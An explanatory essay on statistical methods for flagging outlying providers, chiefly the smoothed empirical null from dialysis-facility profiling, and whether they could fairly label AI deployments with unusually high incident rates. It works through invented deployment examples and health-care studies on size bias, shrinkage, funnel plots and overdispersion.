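# Flagging unusually harmful AI deployments from incident rates: does an empirical-null calibration make the labels fair?

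## Incident rates, expected counts and what a fair label would be

Provider profiling uses statistics to compare hospitals, clinics or surgeons by what happens to their patients. A health authority counts the deaths or readmissions at each provider, estimates how many to expect given who the patients were, and labels the providers whose counts are far from the expected number. A regulator, an insurer or a corporate buyer could do the same with AI systems by counting the harmful events each one produces. Health statisticians know well that some providers look bad because of whom they serve, and the same problem would arise with AI systems. An assistant that mostly answers people in distress will have more incidents than one that mostly formats spreadsheets, even if both are equally safe.

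In *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, Xia, He and colleagues (2019) developed one statistical answer, the smoothed empirical null, for kidney dialysis facilities in the United States. Roughly, the method compares each provider with the spread of results among ordinary providers of its size, which is wider than chance alone would produce. Whether it would make labels on AI systems fair depends on what goes into the labels and what "fair" means.

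### Units, incidents and exposure

A unit is whatever the analyst compares. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for health care providers, such as a hospital, a general practice or a single surgeon. For AI, a unit can be one deployment, the organisation that deploys the system, or the developer of the underlying model. The choice matters because the same model can suit one setting and fail in another. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a language-model system should spend money on a stronger model or a human reviewer, argues this using five types of deployment and treats the deployment policy as what should be evaluated. In the examples below, the unit is the deployment.

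An incident is a countable harmful event, or harmful output, that the analyst attributes to a unit under a stated definition. Under the OECD's widely used definition, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Anyone who wants to calculate rates has to narrow this definition first, because two analysts who read "indirectly" differently would get different counts from the same logs.

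Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. For self-driving cars, it is measured in miles driven, but how to measure it for most other AI is an open question. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) uses hospitals as an example. One could divide the harms by the number of model outputs, clinical decisions informed by an AI recommendation, or patient encounters in which an AI system was running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would give very different rates depending on the measure used.

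Often nobody publishes any of these figures. The OECD framework has 29 fields for describing an incident, but the closest to a measure of exposure is an optional "breadth of deployment" field, which ranges from a pilot project to widespread use. Nobody can compute a rate from those categories. Rates should be easier to calculate for laboratory tests in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, since the testers know how many attempts they made. But *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined nine documents on such tests and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

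### From counts to a flag

Even when the exposure is known, units differ in case mix, the mix of users and tasks they serve (in medicine, the mix of patients). Risk adjustment accounts for the recorded part of that difference. In cardiac surgery, the analyst uses a risk model to predict each patient's chance of dying, then adds up those chances for all of a hospital's patients. The sum is the expected count, E, which is the number of deaths the hospital would have if its patients died at the average rate for patients with the same recorded characteristics.

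The same method works for conversations. The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. Suppose that, across all deployments, programming conversations produce one incident per 10,000 and health conversations produce five per 10,000. Deployment A handles 100,000 programming conversations and 30,000 health conversations, so its expected count is 10 + 15 = 25 incidents. Deployment B handles 1.5 million programming conversations and 500,000 health conversations, so its expected count is 150 + 250 = 400. A service with as many conversations as A, all about programming, would have an expected count of only 13. At these expected counts, its raw incident rate would be about half of A's, even though it would be no safer.

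Suppose A records 33 incidents and B records 520. The incident ratio, O/E, is the observed count O divided by the expected count E. A ratio above 1 means more incidents than expected.

| | Expected (E) | Observed (O) | Incident ratio (O/E) | Z-score | Flag at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment A | 25 | 33 | 1.32 | 1.6 | No |
| Deployment B | 400 | 520 | 1.30 | 6.0 | Yes |

The two ratios are practically the same, and the verdicts are opposite. The reason lies in the Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations of pure chance separate the observed count from the expected one. If incidents strike independently and at the average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. So

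Z = (O − E) / √E

which is 8/5 = 1.6 for A and 120/20 = 6.0 for B. A one-sided test at the 5% level gives a unit the label "worse than expected", a flag, when its Z-score exceeds 1.645. A misses that line by a single incident.

This formula is a little crude for small units. Xia and colleagues take the Poisson probability of a count higher than the observed one, add half the probability of exactly the observed count, and convert the total into a Z-score. That gives about 1.55 for A and 5.7 for B, which leaves both verdicts unchanged.

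The test behind these flags examines the sharp null hypothesis that a unit's true incident ratio, the one it would show over unlimited use, is exactly 1. B's score nearly rules this out, but it doesn't mean that B's conduct is worse than A's. A Z-score combines how far a unit is from average with how much data there is about it, and B's expected count is sixteen times A's. There is also little reason to think that any real deployment sits exactly at the average, since real units usually differ by more than chance would explain (overdispersion).

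### What a label may claim

Readers may take "worse than expected" to mean that the unit is unusual among its peers, that the provider caused the excess, or that the harm is unacceptable in itself. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A Z-score bears directly only on the first, and health authorities say so. NHS England, which runs the English health service, publishes a mortality ratio for each hospital trust, an organisation responsible for one or more hospitals. In the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), 11 of 118 trusts were labelled as having more deaths than expected. NHS England asks readers to treat that label as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and warns that the ratio does not measure quality of care. Five of the 11 trusts had the same label a year earlier. Luck alone would be unlikely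 to produce that many repeats, so some of these trusts probably have a persistent cause for their higher mortality. That cause could be poor care or sicker patients, because unrecorded differences between patients also persist from year to year.

The second claim requires ruling such things out. Hartman, Messana and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Scores for Transplant Center Evaluation*, give a good example of how hard this is. American transplant centres depend on regional organisations to procure donated organs. A centre whose regional organisation performs poorly may do few transplants partly through no fault of its own, and the official risk adjustment has no variable for that organisation's performance. Santoro raises a more basic difficulty for AI in hospitals, which is that you cannot tell from even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision whether the AI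 caused them, because that takes a comparison with care given without it.

The third claim needs a standard that doesn't depend on how other deployments perform. If every deployment on the market gave dangerous medical advice at the same rate, all their incident ratios would be close to 1 and the test would flag hardly any of them. A deployment can also be well above average on a harm so rare and mild that no one needs to act. An authority can replace the average with an external target, as Pavlou and colleagues allow, but someone then has to decide what level of harm is tolerable, which is not a statistical question.

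Flagging picks out only the units that fall outside a range, while ranking puts all of them in order, including the many that differ by chance. A ranks worse than B by incident ratio, but B ranks far worse by Z-score. Neither order deserves much trust, because chance alone moves A's ratio by about 0.2 in either direction. The gap between 1.32 and 1.30 is too small to be meaningful. NHS England's guidance page, *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, calls it "inappropriate" to rank trusts on the mortality ratio. However, under a separate scheme, the *NHS Oversight Framework*, NHS England now publishes league tables that order trusts by their performance across a range of areas.

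### Two conditions for a fair flag

A unit's quality here means how safe the provider's choices of model, filters and human review make it. A fair flagging rule should give units of equal quality the same chance of a flag, whatever their size or case mix.

The size condition, which Xia and colleagues set out to meet, can hold exactly for deployments of average quality. Whether small or large, each should face the same 5% risk of a false flag. The condition cannot hold for truly harmful deployments unless data are discarded, because heavier use yields more evidence and a good test will therefore flag large harmful deployments more often than small ones. This is not unfair to the large harmful deployments, but it would be unfair to flag large deployments of average quality more often than small ones of the same quality.

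Simulation is the cleanest way to check this. Xia and colleagues simulate a set of providers, fix the true effect of one, generate patient outcomes 1,000 times, and count how often each method flags that provider. They repeat this for providers with 10, 25, 50 and 100 patients. In real data the true quality is unknown, so the analyst instead groups units by size and compares the share flagged in each group. Unequal shares indicate unfairness only if large units are as safe as small ones on average, which might not hold if some deployments grew faster than their safety teams.

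The condition on case mix is harder to check because violations come from differences between users that nobody recorded. If two assistants are equally safe but one attracts many users in crisis, and nothing in the logs identifies those users, that assistant's expected count will be too low and its incident ratio too high. A rule can pass the first test by flagging exactly 5% of the units in every size band, yet fail this one badly by giving nearly all the flags in each band to the deployments with the most vulnerable users.

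Any rule will make two kinds of error, and they harm different people. When the rule flags a sound unit, the provider is harmed first. Dialysis facilities with poor results can face financial penalties and even suspension, and hospitals labelled as poor performers can expect intense scrutiny and may lose patients. An AI provider could lose contracts or insurance cover. Santoro reports that several large insurers, including AIG, have already asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. Some of the harm then passes to users. Hartman and colleagues describe a growing concern that judging transplant centres on survival has led them to operate only on the lowest-risk patients and to discard usable kidneys. An AI provider that feared a flag could similarly protect itself by turning away the people whose conversations go wrong most often.

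When the rule misses a harmful unit, the provider faces no penalty, and the harm falls on its users and anyone else affected. A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more harmful deployments. Among 200 sound deployments, a test that actually held false flags to 5% would flag about ten by mistake, and one that held them to 0.2% would usually flag none. Pavlou and colleagues use both levels in their cardiac audits. The 5% level triggers an "alert", which amounts to an informal conversation with the hospital, and the 0.2% level triggers an "alarm", which may start a formal review. This arrangement makes sense because a regulator can tolerate more false flags when the consequences for the flagged unit are milder.

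### Where the method comes from

The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the empirical null in 2004 for studies that run many tests at once. In 2013 two papers applied it to monitoring dialysis facilities, sorting the facilities into size groups and giving each group its own reference distribution. Two facilities of nearly the same size could therefore face different thresholds if they fell on opposite sides of a group boundary. Xia and colleagues fixed this by letting the reference distribution change smoothly with size, and applied their method to deaths at 6,363 facilities between 2012 and 2015. Hartman and colleagues later built a version for kidney transplant centres, because their data covered only 212 centres, too few to sort into groups. *Leveraging Neural Networks to Profile Health Care Providers* (2023) used an individualised empirical null of this kind on Medicare claims.

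A short search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no study that applies an empirical null to AI incident rates. The closest work is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, in which Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) also borrow from health statistics. They point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes up how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them, and how readily people report problems. For self-driving cars, they divide incidents by the autonomous miles recorded by California's motor vehicle department. Deepfakes have no such record, so they use the popularity of the main software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. They study whether a type of incident is spreading or coming under control over time, and do not compare one provider with another. Their data would hardly support that comparison, since they have only 75 self-driving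 incidents over more than ten years, with none in 57% of the months.

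## Why a test against the average flags too many large units

Deployment B gets a flag and deployment A does not, because B is larger. Why size matters so much is easiest to see in the linear model from which Xia and colleagues start. It describes a patient outcome on a continuous scale, where higher is worse:

outcome = μ + α + βX + ε

Here μ is the overall mean, α is the provider effect, with standard deviation σα across providers, βX is the contribution of the patient's recorded characteristics, and ε is noise that differs from patient to patient, with standard deviation σw. The provider effect includes everything that a provider's patients have in common and the records leave out, such as poverty and unrecorded illnesses as well as the quality of care.

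Risk adjustment subtracts βX. Averaging over a provider's n patients then leaves α plus an average of n noise terms, which has variance σw²/n. The usual Z-score compares this average with the noise alone:

Z = (adjusted mean − μ) / (σw/√n)

If α is exactly zero, Z has a variance of 1 and the threshold of 1.645 gives the promised 5% of false flags. Across real providers, though, the numerator has variance σα² + σw²/n. Dividing that by σw²/n gives

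variance of Z = 1 + n·σα²/σw²

The 1 comes from chance, while the other term comes from overdispersion and grows in proportion to the number of patients. Adding patients averages out the noise but doesn't change α, so a provider with even a slightly positive α will exceed any fixed threshold once n is large enough.

Incident counts behave in the same way. If the true incident ratios of deployments have mean 1 and standard deviation τ, an observed count has a variance of about E + τ²E², and Z has a variance of about 1 + E·τ². With τ = 0.3, the standard deviation of Z is 1.8 among deployments of A's size and 6.1 among those of B's size. If the true ratios follow a normal distribution, the test will flag 18% of the deployments of A's size and 39% of those of B's size. If the whole spread comes from unrecorded differences between users, all these deployments are equally safe, but the large ones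 are about twice as likely to be falsely flagged.

A stricter threshold makes this imbalance worse. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), which issues guidance for England's clinical audits, sets the "alarm" level at three standard deviations from the target in *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017). At that level, the test would flag 31% of deployments of B's size but only 5% of those of A's size. HQIP also warns that with large numbers of patients, a statistically significant difference may not be clinically significant.

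The cardiac audits in Pavlou and colleagues allow a rough check of the variance formula. After risk adjustment, differences between the 41 hospitals performing adult heart surgery in England and Wales accounted for only about 2% of the variation in patients' outcomes. Yet the variance of the hospitals' Z-scores was 4.39 times what chance would produce. The hospitals averaged about 43 deaths each, and their true death rates varied by about 28% either way, so the formula predicts 1 + 43 × 0.28², or about 4.4. For 88 hospitals that open narrowed heart arteries, the formula predicts 4.2, and the observed figure was 4.45.

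The effect of size can be milder than in the invented example. Among the dialysis facilities, the test against the average flagged 10.9% of the smallest third, 11.4% of the middle third and 14.0% of the largest third. All three figures are at least double the intended 5%.

### Fixed effects, shrinkage and total variation

The test described so far, the fixed-effects test, estimates each provider's effect from that provider's own patients. It doesn't pull the estimate towards other providers' results, so the estimate is unbiased. If all the variation between providers came from the quality of care, a large provider with slightly bad results would be giving slightly worse care, and a regulator might want to know. Xia and colleagues prefer fixed effects in that case.

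The random-effects approach treats provider effects as draws from a common distribution and shrinks each estimate towards the overall mean:

shrunken estimate = R × (adjusted mean − μ), with R = σα² / (σα² + σw²/n)

R is close to 0 for a very small provider and close to 1 for a very large one. The best argument for shrinkage is that a small provider's terrible year is probably partly bad luck, so its next year will probably be nearer the average. By allowing for this, shrinkage reduces the estimates' average squared error across all providers.

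But shrinkage increases the error for providers far from the mean, which are the ones a regulator is trying to find, even though it reduces the error on average. Xia and colleagues plot the errors for providers with 100 patients, σα = 1 and σw = 5, so R = 0.8. Without shrinkage, the mean squared error is 0.25 for every provider. With shrinkage, it is 0.16 + 0.04α², where α is the provider's true distance from the mean. That is 0.16 for a provider exactly at the mean and 0.20 on average. For a provider three standard deviations from the mean, it is 0.52, more than twice the error without shrinkage, because the estimate leaves out a fifth of a large effect. In this example, shrinkage increases the error for every provider more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

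Shrinkage also does not stop the test from flagging too many large units. The random-effects Z-score is the fixed-effects one multiplied by √R, which is almost 1 for large units. With τ = 0.3, A's score drops from 1.6 to 1.3, while B's drops only from 6.0 to 5.9.

Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, explain that comparing a shrunken estimate with the mean only tests whether a provider belongs in the upper or lower half of the distribution. If providers normally vary around the mean, being above it is not unusual. Their examples show that the test can flag too many providers or too few. For infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile* in 163 English hospital trusts, about 87% of the variance at a typical trust came from true differences in rates, and shrinkage made almost no difference to which trusts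 stood out. For deaths after heart surgery in 37 New York hospitals, where risk adjustment was thorough, true differences accounted for only 17% of the variance, and the shrinkage test missed a hospital with unusually low mortality that the other tests identified.

Jones and Spiegelhalter still recommend shrinkage, but with a more demanding benchmark than the average, such as an external target or a high percentile of the distribution. With τ = 0.3, B's true ratio is almost certainly above 1 but has practically no chance of exceeding 1.5. A's true ratio has about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.5.

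The remaining approach keeps the unshrunken estimate and divides it by the total variation, both between and within providers:

Z = (adjusted mean − μ) / √(σα² + σw²/n)

Defenders of the empirical null point out that risk adjustment is never complete, so some spread between sound providers is unavoidable. They argue that a provider should be labeled only if it stands out from that spread. Measured against that spread, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.0, so neither is flagged. A deployment of B's size would need an incident ratio of about 1.50 to be flagged, and one of A's size would need about 1.59.

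The simulation by Xia and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the tests. It has 200 providers of equal size, with σα = 1 and σw = 4. The table shows the chance of flagging the provider whose true effect they fixed, when it has 10 patients and when it has 100. These chances are calculated from the formulas using the simulation's settings.

| True provider effect | Patients | Fixed effects | Shrinkage | Total variation |
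|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 10 | 11% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 100 | 35% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 10 | 20% | 3% | 10% |
| 1 standard deviation | 100 | 80% | 77% | 3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 10 | 47% | 14% | 30% |
| 2 standard deviations | 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 72% |

About one provider in six is at least one standard deviation worse than the mean, so an effect of that size is common. With 100 patients, the fixed-effects and shrinkage tests flag a provider with an effect of that size about four times in five. HQIP describes models with shrinkage as conservative, giving fewer false positives and more false negatives. In the table, the shrinkage test is conservative with 10 patients but hardly so with 100.

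Across all simulated providers, the fixed-effects test would flag 10% of those with 10 patients and 27% of those with 100, while the total-variation test would flag 5% at either size. But if a provider with 100 patients is one standard deviation worse than the mean because its care is bad, the total-variation test has only a 3% chance of flagging it.

### Funnel plots and corrections for overdispersion

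Regulators often present these comparisons as a funnel plot, with each unit's ratio on the vertical axis and its size, such as its expected count E, on the horizontal. A horizontal line marks the target, and control limits on either side show how far from it chance could plausibly move the ratio of a unit of each size. For incident ratios, the limits are roughly 1 ± k/√E, where k is usually 2 or 3, so they narrow as units get larger, and a regulator can draw them before seeing any results. With k = 2, the limits are 0.6 and 1.4 for a deployment of A's size, and 0.9 and 1.1 for one of B's.

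The plot works well when chance explains most of the variation. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) plotted the change in infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, at 168 English trusts. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, compared with about eight expected by chance alone. With heavy overdispersion, a large part of the sample can fall outside the limits.

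One remedy is to widen the limits by the same factor for every unit. The analyst averages the squares of all the Z-scores to get an overdispersion factor φ, which should be about 1 if only chance is at work, and multiplies the width of the limits by √φ. This makes sense if the noise within each unit is larger than the Poisson formula implies, but the widened limits still narrow toward the target as units grow. Suppose that half of all deployments are the size of A and half the size of B, with τ = 0.3 as before. Then φ is about 20, and a 5% test with this correction flags 11% of the large deployments and almost none of the small ones. The overall rate is just under 6%, close to the intended 5%, so it hides the difference between large and small deployments.

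The additive correction adds τ² to the variance of each ratio, which makes it the total-variation test in graphical form. Its limits level off at a fixed distance from the target instead of converging on it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend this version because real funnels often stop narrowing among the largest institutions, so it usually fits better. The two corrections can flag different institutions. When they were compared on deaths after emergency admission in the third quarter of 2006, only the additive one left Mid Staffordshire, a trust that later became the subject of a public inquiry into poor care, outside the upper 99.8% limit.

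When units differ little, the methods mostly agree. Pavlou and colleagues compared the multiplicative correction with two random-effects models that, despite their name, judge hospitals against total variation. The methods' Z-scores were very highly correlated, but borderline labels changed. One heart surgery hospital received an alert under the multiplicative correction but no label under either random-effects model.

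All these corrections treat the extra spread as ordinary, whatever its cause. Spiegelhalter and colleagues list poor risk adjustment, institutions' policy choices and real differences in quality among the possible causes. Policy choices may matter a good deal in an example from Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues (2018), who examined in *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* how often 56 German neurology and psychiatry practices prescribed drugs from the lowest of three evidence-based categories. About a quarter of the practices lay above the upper limits, and φ was 32. After the additive correction, only three practices stood out. But doctors decide what to prescribe, and the patient characteristics in the data explained little of their prescribing, so the correction may have hidden much of the behaviour that the exercise was meant to find.

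For this reason, some analysts would rather explain overdispersion than correct for it. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats statistical correction as a last resort, after adding the missing covariates to the risk adjustment. This is sound advice when those covariates exist. HQIP also wants audits to keep looking for the sources of the excess variation, but accepts that risk adjustment will always be incomplete.

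Wide limits can leave much of the variation between units unexamined, as data from Dutch intensive care show. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) covers 877 yearly results from 88 units. Only 12 results fell outside 99.8% limits with a multiplicative correction. The paper measures the differences between units with the median odds ratio. This compares two patients with the same recorded risk in two randomly chosen units, divides the higher odds of death by the lower, and takes the median over many such pairs. The ratio was 1.212 for all the results and still 1.205 without the 12 outliers. Some units stayed near the top of the funnel for years without crossing the limit, so a yearly flag would never have prompted anyone to check why. The study did not look into the causes, and these units may have had sicker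 patients than the records showed.

### How extreme units hide themselves

Anyone who judges units against their total variation has to estimate that variation from the same units, including the bad ones. Hirsch and colleagues call this a fundamental paradox of profiling. The more the deviant units shape the model of normal performance, the harder they become to detect.

Xia and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating 3,000 providers, 5% of which had effects four standard deviations from the mean, half of them good and half bad. If the estimate of σα² fully includes these outliers, it rises from 1 to 1.75. For a provider with 125 patients whose true effect is two standard deviations worse than the mean, the chance of a flag then falls from 76% to 24%. The total-variation test lost power in this way in the simulation, most of all for large providers. A few very dangerous AI deployments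 could similarly keep less dangerous but still harmful ones from being flagged.

Analysts often limit the influence of outliers by Winsorising the Z-scores before estimating their spread. With 10% Winsorising, they replace the highest tenth of the scores with the value at the 90th percentile and the lowest tenth with the value at the 10th. This also trims ordinary variation. If the Z-scores follow a normal distribution and no unit is extreme, it lowers their estimated variance by about a third, so the limits come out too narrow. Spiegelhalter and colleagues had a factor to correct for this but generally left it out because it made the limits rather wide.

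Pavlou and colleagues point out that someone also has to choose what share of the scores to pull in. They suggest that an authority could instead set the tolerable variation between units from historical data and publish it before the analysis. That would stop this year's outliers from widening their own limits, but a new kind of AI deployment would not have the historical data. The smoothed empirical null estimates the spread from current data, using only the central bulk of the Z-scores.

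## The smoothed empirical null, step by step

Efron devised the empirical null for studies that run many tests at once, such as a search through thousands of genes for those linked to a disease. Nearly all the genes will have no link, so their Z-scores should follow the standard normal distribution, with a few extreme values in the tails. Efron pointed out that real histograms can be wider than this even in the middle, where the genes with no link lie. If the standard normal curve doesn't fit the middle, we have little reason to trust it in the tails. Efron therefore fitted a normal curve to the central scores and judged the extreme ones against that curve.

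Kalbfleisch and Wolfe proposed the same approach for health care providers in 2013. He, Dahlerus and colleagues (2019), in *The profile inter‐unit reliability*, give the rule in its simplest form, for providers of roughly equal size. If the fitted curve has mean m and standard deviation s, a one-sided 5% test flags a provider when

Z > m + 1.645·s

The test against the average is the special case in which m is 0 and s is 1. "Null" means something different for providers than for genes. Most genes have no link with a given disease, but hardly any dialysis facility has exactly average results. The null for providers therefore describes an ordinary facility, and its width includes whatever makes ordinary facilities differ from one another.

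An early application shows how much this can matter. *Evaluating hospital readmission rates in dialysis facilities; adjusting for hospital effects* (He, Kalbfleisch and colleagues, 2013) studied 489,493 hospital discharges of dialysis patients in 2009, about 31% of which were followed by an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The study split 5,158 dialysis facilities into three groups by number of discharges and fitted a separate null to each group. The table gives the share of facilities that a one-sided 2.5% test flagged as worse than expected.

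| Discharges per facility | Sharp null | Empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 57 | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 58 to 109 | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 110 to 614 | 16.4% | 3.7% |

Under the sharp null, the largest facilities were about seven times as likely to be flagged as the smallest. These figures are adjusted for differences between the discharging hospitals, but the adjustment barely helped. Without it, the test flagged 16.9% of the largest facilities. The empirical null removed most of the imbalance and left the smallest facilities slightly more likely to be flagged than the largest. It also more than doubled the number of small facilities flagged, so the fitted cut-off for that group must have been lower than the usual 1.96. An empirical null can therefore be stricter on some providers than the sharp null.

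### From counts to individual cut-offs

The smoothed version replaces the three groups with a cut-off for every unit. Xia and colleagues begin with their Poisson-based Z-scores. In symbols, if X is a Poisson variable with mean E, then

p = P(X > O) + ½·P(X = O)

Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. Counting only half the probability of the observed count matters most for units with no incidents. The probability of seeing zero incidents or more is 1, which would correspond to a Z-score of minus infinity. With the half, a unit with three expected incidents and none observed scores −1.96.

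The analyst then sorts the units by size and divides them into groups with equal numbers of units. For dialysis facilities, size means patient-years of treatment. For AI deployments, the expected count is the natural measure of size, because the variance of Z grows in proportion to it. Xia and colleagues found that 50 to 300 units per group worked well, or about 20 to 130 groups for their 6,363 facilities. Larger groups give a more reliable estimate of the spread within each group, but leave fewer points for the line the analyst fits later.

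Within each group, the aim is to estimate the mean and spread of the ordinary units without letting the extreme ones interfere. A first rough estimate of both, from a robust method that gives distant scores little or no weight, marks out a central interval. It usually extends 1.28 or 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean, which covers 80% or 90% of a normal distribution. The model then assumes that a proportion π of the units are ordinary, with Z-scores from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that all the others have scores outside the interval. If Q is the chance that an ordinary unit falls inside, the likelihood of the data is

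L = (πQ)^N₀ × (1 − πQ)^N₁ × ∏ [φ(Zᵢ; m, s) / Q]

Here N₀ units fall inside the interval and N₁ fall outside, φ is the normal density, and the product runs over the units inside. The analyst chooses the m, s and π that maximize L.

A unit in the tail affects this formula only by being counted in N₁, the number of units outside the interval. If its Z-score rose from 5 to 50, L would not change, whereas the sum of squares in an ordinary variance calculation would increase by 2,475. The model also requires no assumption about how the extreme units are distributed, except that they lie outside the interval.

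Dividing by Q corrects for the missing tails. The central 80% of a standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.66, so an analyst who discarded the outer scores and used the standard deviation of the rest would make the null far too narrow. Winsorised scores need a separate correction for the same problem, but the truncated likelihood does not.

This protection is limited because a harmful unit whose score falls inside the interval counts as ordinary. Xia and colleagues also search only values of π between 0.5 and 1, so the fit assumes that at least half the units are ordinary. If a third of AI deployments shared a moderately harmful flaw, many of them would fall inside the interval and widen or shift the null.

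Each group now has an estimated variance, and the analyst fits a straight line through these estimates:

variance of Z = γ₀ + γ₁ × size

The line is straight because the variance is about 1 + τ²E, by the formula in the last section. If size is measured by the expected count, γ₀ should be near 1 and γ₁ near τ². The fit starts with ordinary least squares, then repeats with new weights until the line stops changing. Each group's weight is its number of units divided by the square of its fitted variance, because large variances are harder to estimate precisely. With τ = 0.3, a group of deployments of A's size would get about 130 times the weight of a group with the same number of deployments of B's size.

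For the mean, the analyst draws a smooth curve through the group means, again giving less weight to groups with more variable scores. In the dialysis data, the mean was below the zero one might expect in every size group, at −0.02 for small facilities, −0.07 for medium ones and −0.13 for large ones. A moving mean compares each unit with others of its own size. That is fair if size brings some unrecorded advantage or handicap, but it also hides any real difference in safety between large and small units. Suppose deployments of B's size typically had a true incident ratio of 1.1 because their developers had expanded carelessly. Their mean Z-score would be 2, and the cut-off for each would also rise by 2.

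The method flags a unit if its Z-score is more than 1.645 of its own fitted standard deviations above its own fitted mean. An authority that holds providers responsible for part of the ordinary spread can narrow the null by setting the uncontrolled share, λ, below 1. If λ is 1, provider effects are normally distributed, and there are no outliers, the results are almost identical to those of the total-variation test.

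### Why a smooth curve replaced three size groups

Xia and colleagues first fitted three separate nulls to their dialysis data. The standard deviations were 1.23 for small facilities, 1.40 for medium ones and 1.61 for large ones. With the means above, these give cut-offs of about 2.00, 2.23 and 2.52. The boundary between medium and large was 302.8 patient-years, so a facility with a Z-score of 2.4 would be flagged if it had 302 patient-years but not if it had 303.

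Using a single cut-off within each group also causes a less visible problem. The large facilities, for example, ranged from 303 to 1,570 patient-years, so their shared cut-off was too strict for the largest and too lenient for the smallest. This is a milder version of the unfairness that the groups were meant to remove. More groups would reduce the problem but create more boundaries, and no principle determines the right number. Switching to the smooth curve changed the labels of 27 facilities, while 367 were flagged under both versions.

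The smoothed method still uses groups, but only to supply points for the line and the curve. Hartman and colleagues object that the choice of groups is arbitrary and that a different number of groups would change the list of flagged providers. Xia and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 60 in a simulation with 2,000 providers and found that the fitted curves hardly moved. Both can be right, because a tiny shift in a curve can change the label of a provider that lies almost on it. A regulator could deal with this by fixing the number of groups before seeing the results.

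### Outliers in simulation

Xia and colleagues ran the smoothed empirical null on the simulated providers from the last section, where 3,000 providers, 5% of them far from the mean, could disable the total-variation test. They gave each provider a random number of patients between 10 and 150, fixed the true effect of one provider, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The smoothed null flagged that provider almost exactly as often as a test that used the true variances, which no real analyst would know.

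The empirical null therefore recovers nearly all the power that the total-variation test loses because of the outliers. For a provider with 25 patients that is two standard deviations worse than the mean, the outliers reduce the chance of a flag from 45% to 25%, a smaller loss than with 125 patients. Extra patients add almost no power to the contaminated test, because its cut-off depends mainly on the inflated estimate of the variation between providers.

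These outliers were convenient, however, because they sat four standard deviations from the mean, half on each side, so few of them could fall in the central interval. Hartman and colleagues tried a harder case, with 212 transplant centres of which 10% were outliers, each about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. Their version of the empirical null kept its power, and its results were stable when they changed the width of the central interval. The older method estimates the spread from all the Z-scores after Winsorising, and its results changed greatly with the amount of Winsorising. With little or none, it severely overestimated the spread and missed many more of the bad centres.

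Neither study simulated a market in which a large minority of providers are moderately bad. This might well happen with AI deployments, since a flaw in one popular model would affect every deployment built on it.

### Results for dialysis facilities

When Xia and colleagues applied the smoothed null to dialysis deaths, they included only facilities with at least three expected deaths. The largest expected count was 309, which is lower than deployment B's in the invented example. The table compares the two tests at the 5% level.

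| Size of facility | Sharp null | Smoothed empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Medium | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Large | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The sharp null flagged 768 facilities, or 12.1% of the total, and the smoothed null flagged about half as many. Under the sharp null, the share of facilities flagged rises with size, and the differences between size groups are larger than chance would easily explain. The share no longer rises with size under the smoothed null, and chance could easily explain the remaining differences.

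The rates are still a little above 5%. Xia and colleagues suggest that some facilities may be real outliers, which a test should flag in addition to its 5% of false alarms. Separate evidence from a later set of dialysis deaths supports this. He and colleagues (2019) propose splitting each facility's patients at random into two halves and checking how often a facility flagged on one half is also flagged on the other. They convert this frequency into a score between 0 and 1. A score higher than the share of the variance that comes from differences between facilities suggests outliers. The National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures for American health care, reviewed the official mortality ratio for dialysis facilities. Its *Measure Worksheet* gives a score of 0.77 and a share of 0.5.

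But a facility can be a persistent outlier because of its patients as well as its care, and splitting the patients at random gives both halves the same unrecorded problems. The same check on AI logs would have this weakness. It would also be almost useless for very large deployments, since each half would contain enough data to reproduce nearly any label.

Large and small dialysis facilities now have roughly the same chance of being flagged, so the results meet the size condition for a fair flag, as far as real data can show. This is partly true by construction, because the method fits the null to facilities of each size and then applies it to the same facilities. A second simulation by Xia and colleagues gives better evidence, because the true provider effects were known. It had 2,000 providers with 10 to 200 patients each, and no provider's effect was an outlier. The sharp null flagged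 about 15% of the small providers and more than 25% of the large ones, while the smoothed null flagged around 5% at every size.

The results don't show that the method meets the condition on case mix. Among units of the same size, the smoothed null subtracts the same mean from every Z-score and divides by the same standard deviation, so it can't change their order. If the facilities with the sickest patients had the highest scores before calibration, they will still have the highest scores afterwards and be the first to be flagged, although there will be fewer flags overall.

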